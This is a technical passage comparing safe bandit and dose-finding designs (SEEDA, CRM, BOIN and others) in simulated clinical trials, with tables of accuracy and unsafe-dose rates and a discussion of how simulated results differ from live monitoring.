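Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested SEEDA (safe efficacy exploration dose allocation) on one of the same scenarios in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*. The first dose helps 10% of patients, the second 35%, and each of the other four 60%. The side-effect rates of the six doses, in order, are 1%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 45% and 60%. The last two doses are unsafe, and the third is best because it is the lowest with the full benefit.

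| Method | Patients per trial | Trials recommending the third dose | Patients given an unsafe dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTA-RA | 60 | 54.9% | 15.4% |
| TS_A | 60 | 59.4% | 8.2% |
| UCB | 900 | 54.0% | 45.0% |
| CRM | 900 | 0% | 63.0% |
| SEEDA | 900 | 47.2% | 17.2% |
| SEEDA-Plateau | 900 | 86.6% | 15.9% |

The 60-patient results are from Aziz and colleagues and the others are from Shen and colleagues. SEEDA-Plateau, which assumes that the benefit levels off, was the most accurate, but it gave about 143 patients an unsafe dose, compared with about five under TS_A. SEEDA's low accuracy understates its performance, because it recommended the equally effective fourth dose in another 47.4% of trials. The results also understate CRM's performance, because it targets the dose with the toxicity rate closest to 35%, which here is the fifth dose, at 45%.

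SEEDA chooses its permitted doses using a low estimate of each dose's side-effect rate, so they form an optimistic safe set, although Shen and colleagues describe them as meeting the limit with high confidence. The method also gives every dose once at the start. It aims to keep the average side-effect rate over the whole trial within the limit, so it controls only net violation.

### Scenarios that favour a method

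A method's results can depend on where the correct dose lies. *BE-BOIN* compares designs for trials in which side effects may appear late. The BE-BOIN design belongs to the BOIN family, which raises, repeats or lowers the dose according to the side-effect rate at the current dose. *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs* gives formulas for the rates at which the dose changes. For a 30% target, with 18% treated as too low and 42% as too high, the dose goes up if the rate is at most 23.6% and down if it is above 35.9%. If one of the first three patients has a side effect, the rate is 33%, so the next group gets the same dose.

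On average, BE-BOIN found the maximum tolerated dose in 55.4% of simulated trials, compared with 52.0% for a CRM version, which also overdosed 3.9 more patients per trial. But when the highest dose was the correct one, the CRM version found it in 86.9% of trials and BE-BOIN in only 67.9%, because the CRM version tends to raise doses aggressively. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* makes each of five doses the correct one in turn, to guard against favouring a design that does best at particular doses.

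A high error rate may also matter little if the doses have similar toxicity rates. In one scenario in *A phase I dose-finding design with incorporation of historical information*, the target is 20% and the five doses have rates of 20%, 22%, 23%, 25% and 27%. No design can reliably tell the first two apart with 30 patients, but choosing the second would exceed the target by only two percentage points. The size of the excess is therefore worth reporting alongside the error rate.

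### Simulated, recorded and live results

Several of these studies use real data, but only for part of the problem.

| Study | Taken from real data | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues, driving | Nothing | The car, the road and the feedback |
| Katz-Samuels and Bagherjeiran, bidding | Auction data from 2013 | The choice of strategies |
| Katz-Samuels and Bagherjeiran, arthritis | Average results for each treatment | Individual patients |
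| Shen and colleagues, two drug datasets | How the response changes with dose | Side effects and individual patients |

None of these experiments is a live test. The drug datasets had no records of side effects, so Shen and colleagues generated them from the same formula that SEEDA fits. Their results therefore can't show how SEEDA performs when the formula is wrong. Aziz and colleagues provide a tougher test by using the same prior guesses in all nine scenarios, including some where the guesses are far from the true rates.

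In actual trials, doctors mostly use simpler methods. In 2020, Shen and colleagues described 3+3, CRM and their variants as the standard adaptive designs. Trials also depart from the plan, for example when a group has more or fewer patients than expected. CRM can still choose the next dose then, because it can update its curve at any time.

Simulations with known means help designers find programming errors, compare methods on identical problems and estimate how often a particular mistake occurs. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate on that problem is below about 0.3%. This figure doesn't carry over to a live system where costs drift, feedback arrives late or the recorded cost misses part of the harm. Designers can simulate these conditions only if they anticipate them.

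Mistakes are also harder to detect in a live system than in simulation, because the operator knows the arm counts and the mixture in each round but can only estimate the mixture's expected cost. Confirming at 99% confidence that a fixed mixture exceeds the limit by 0.05 may take about 4,239 rounds, the same number as certifying an arm with that gap, and by then the cumulative violation is about 212.

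Regret is even harder to monitor, because the operator doesn't know the best safe mixture. In the three-arm example, suppose the learner wrongly estimates B's cost as 0.5 and stops playing it. It then calculates that the best safe choice is C alone, so its estimated regret stays at zero while its true regret rises by 0.1 per round. The operator can detect this only by collecting new data on B. Playing B instead of C in 1% of rounds would give about 100 samples over 10,000 rounds and reduce the total reward by about 10 units.
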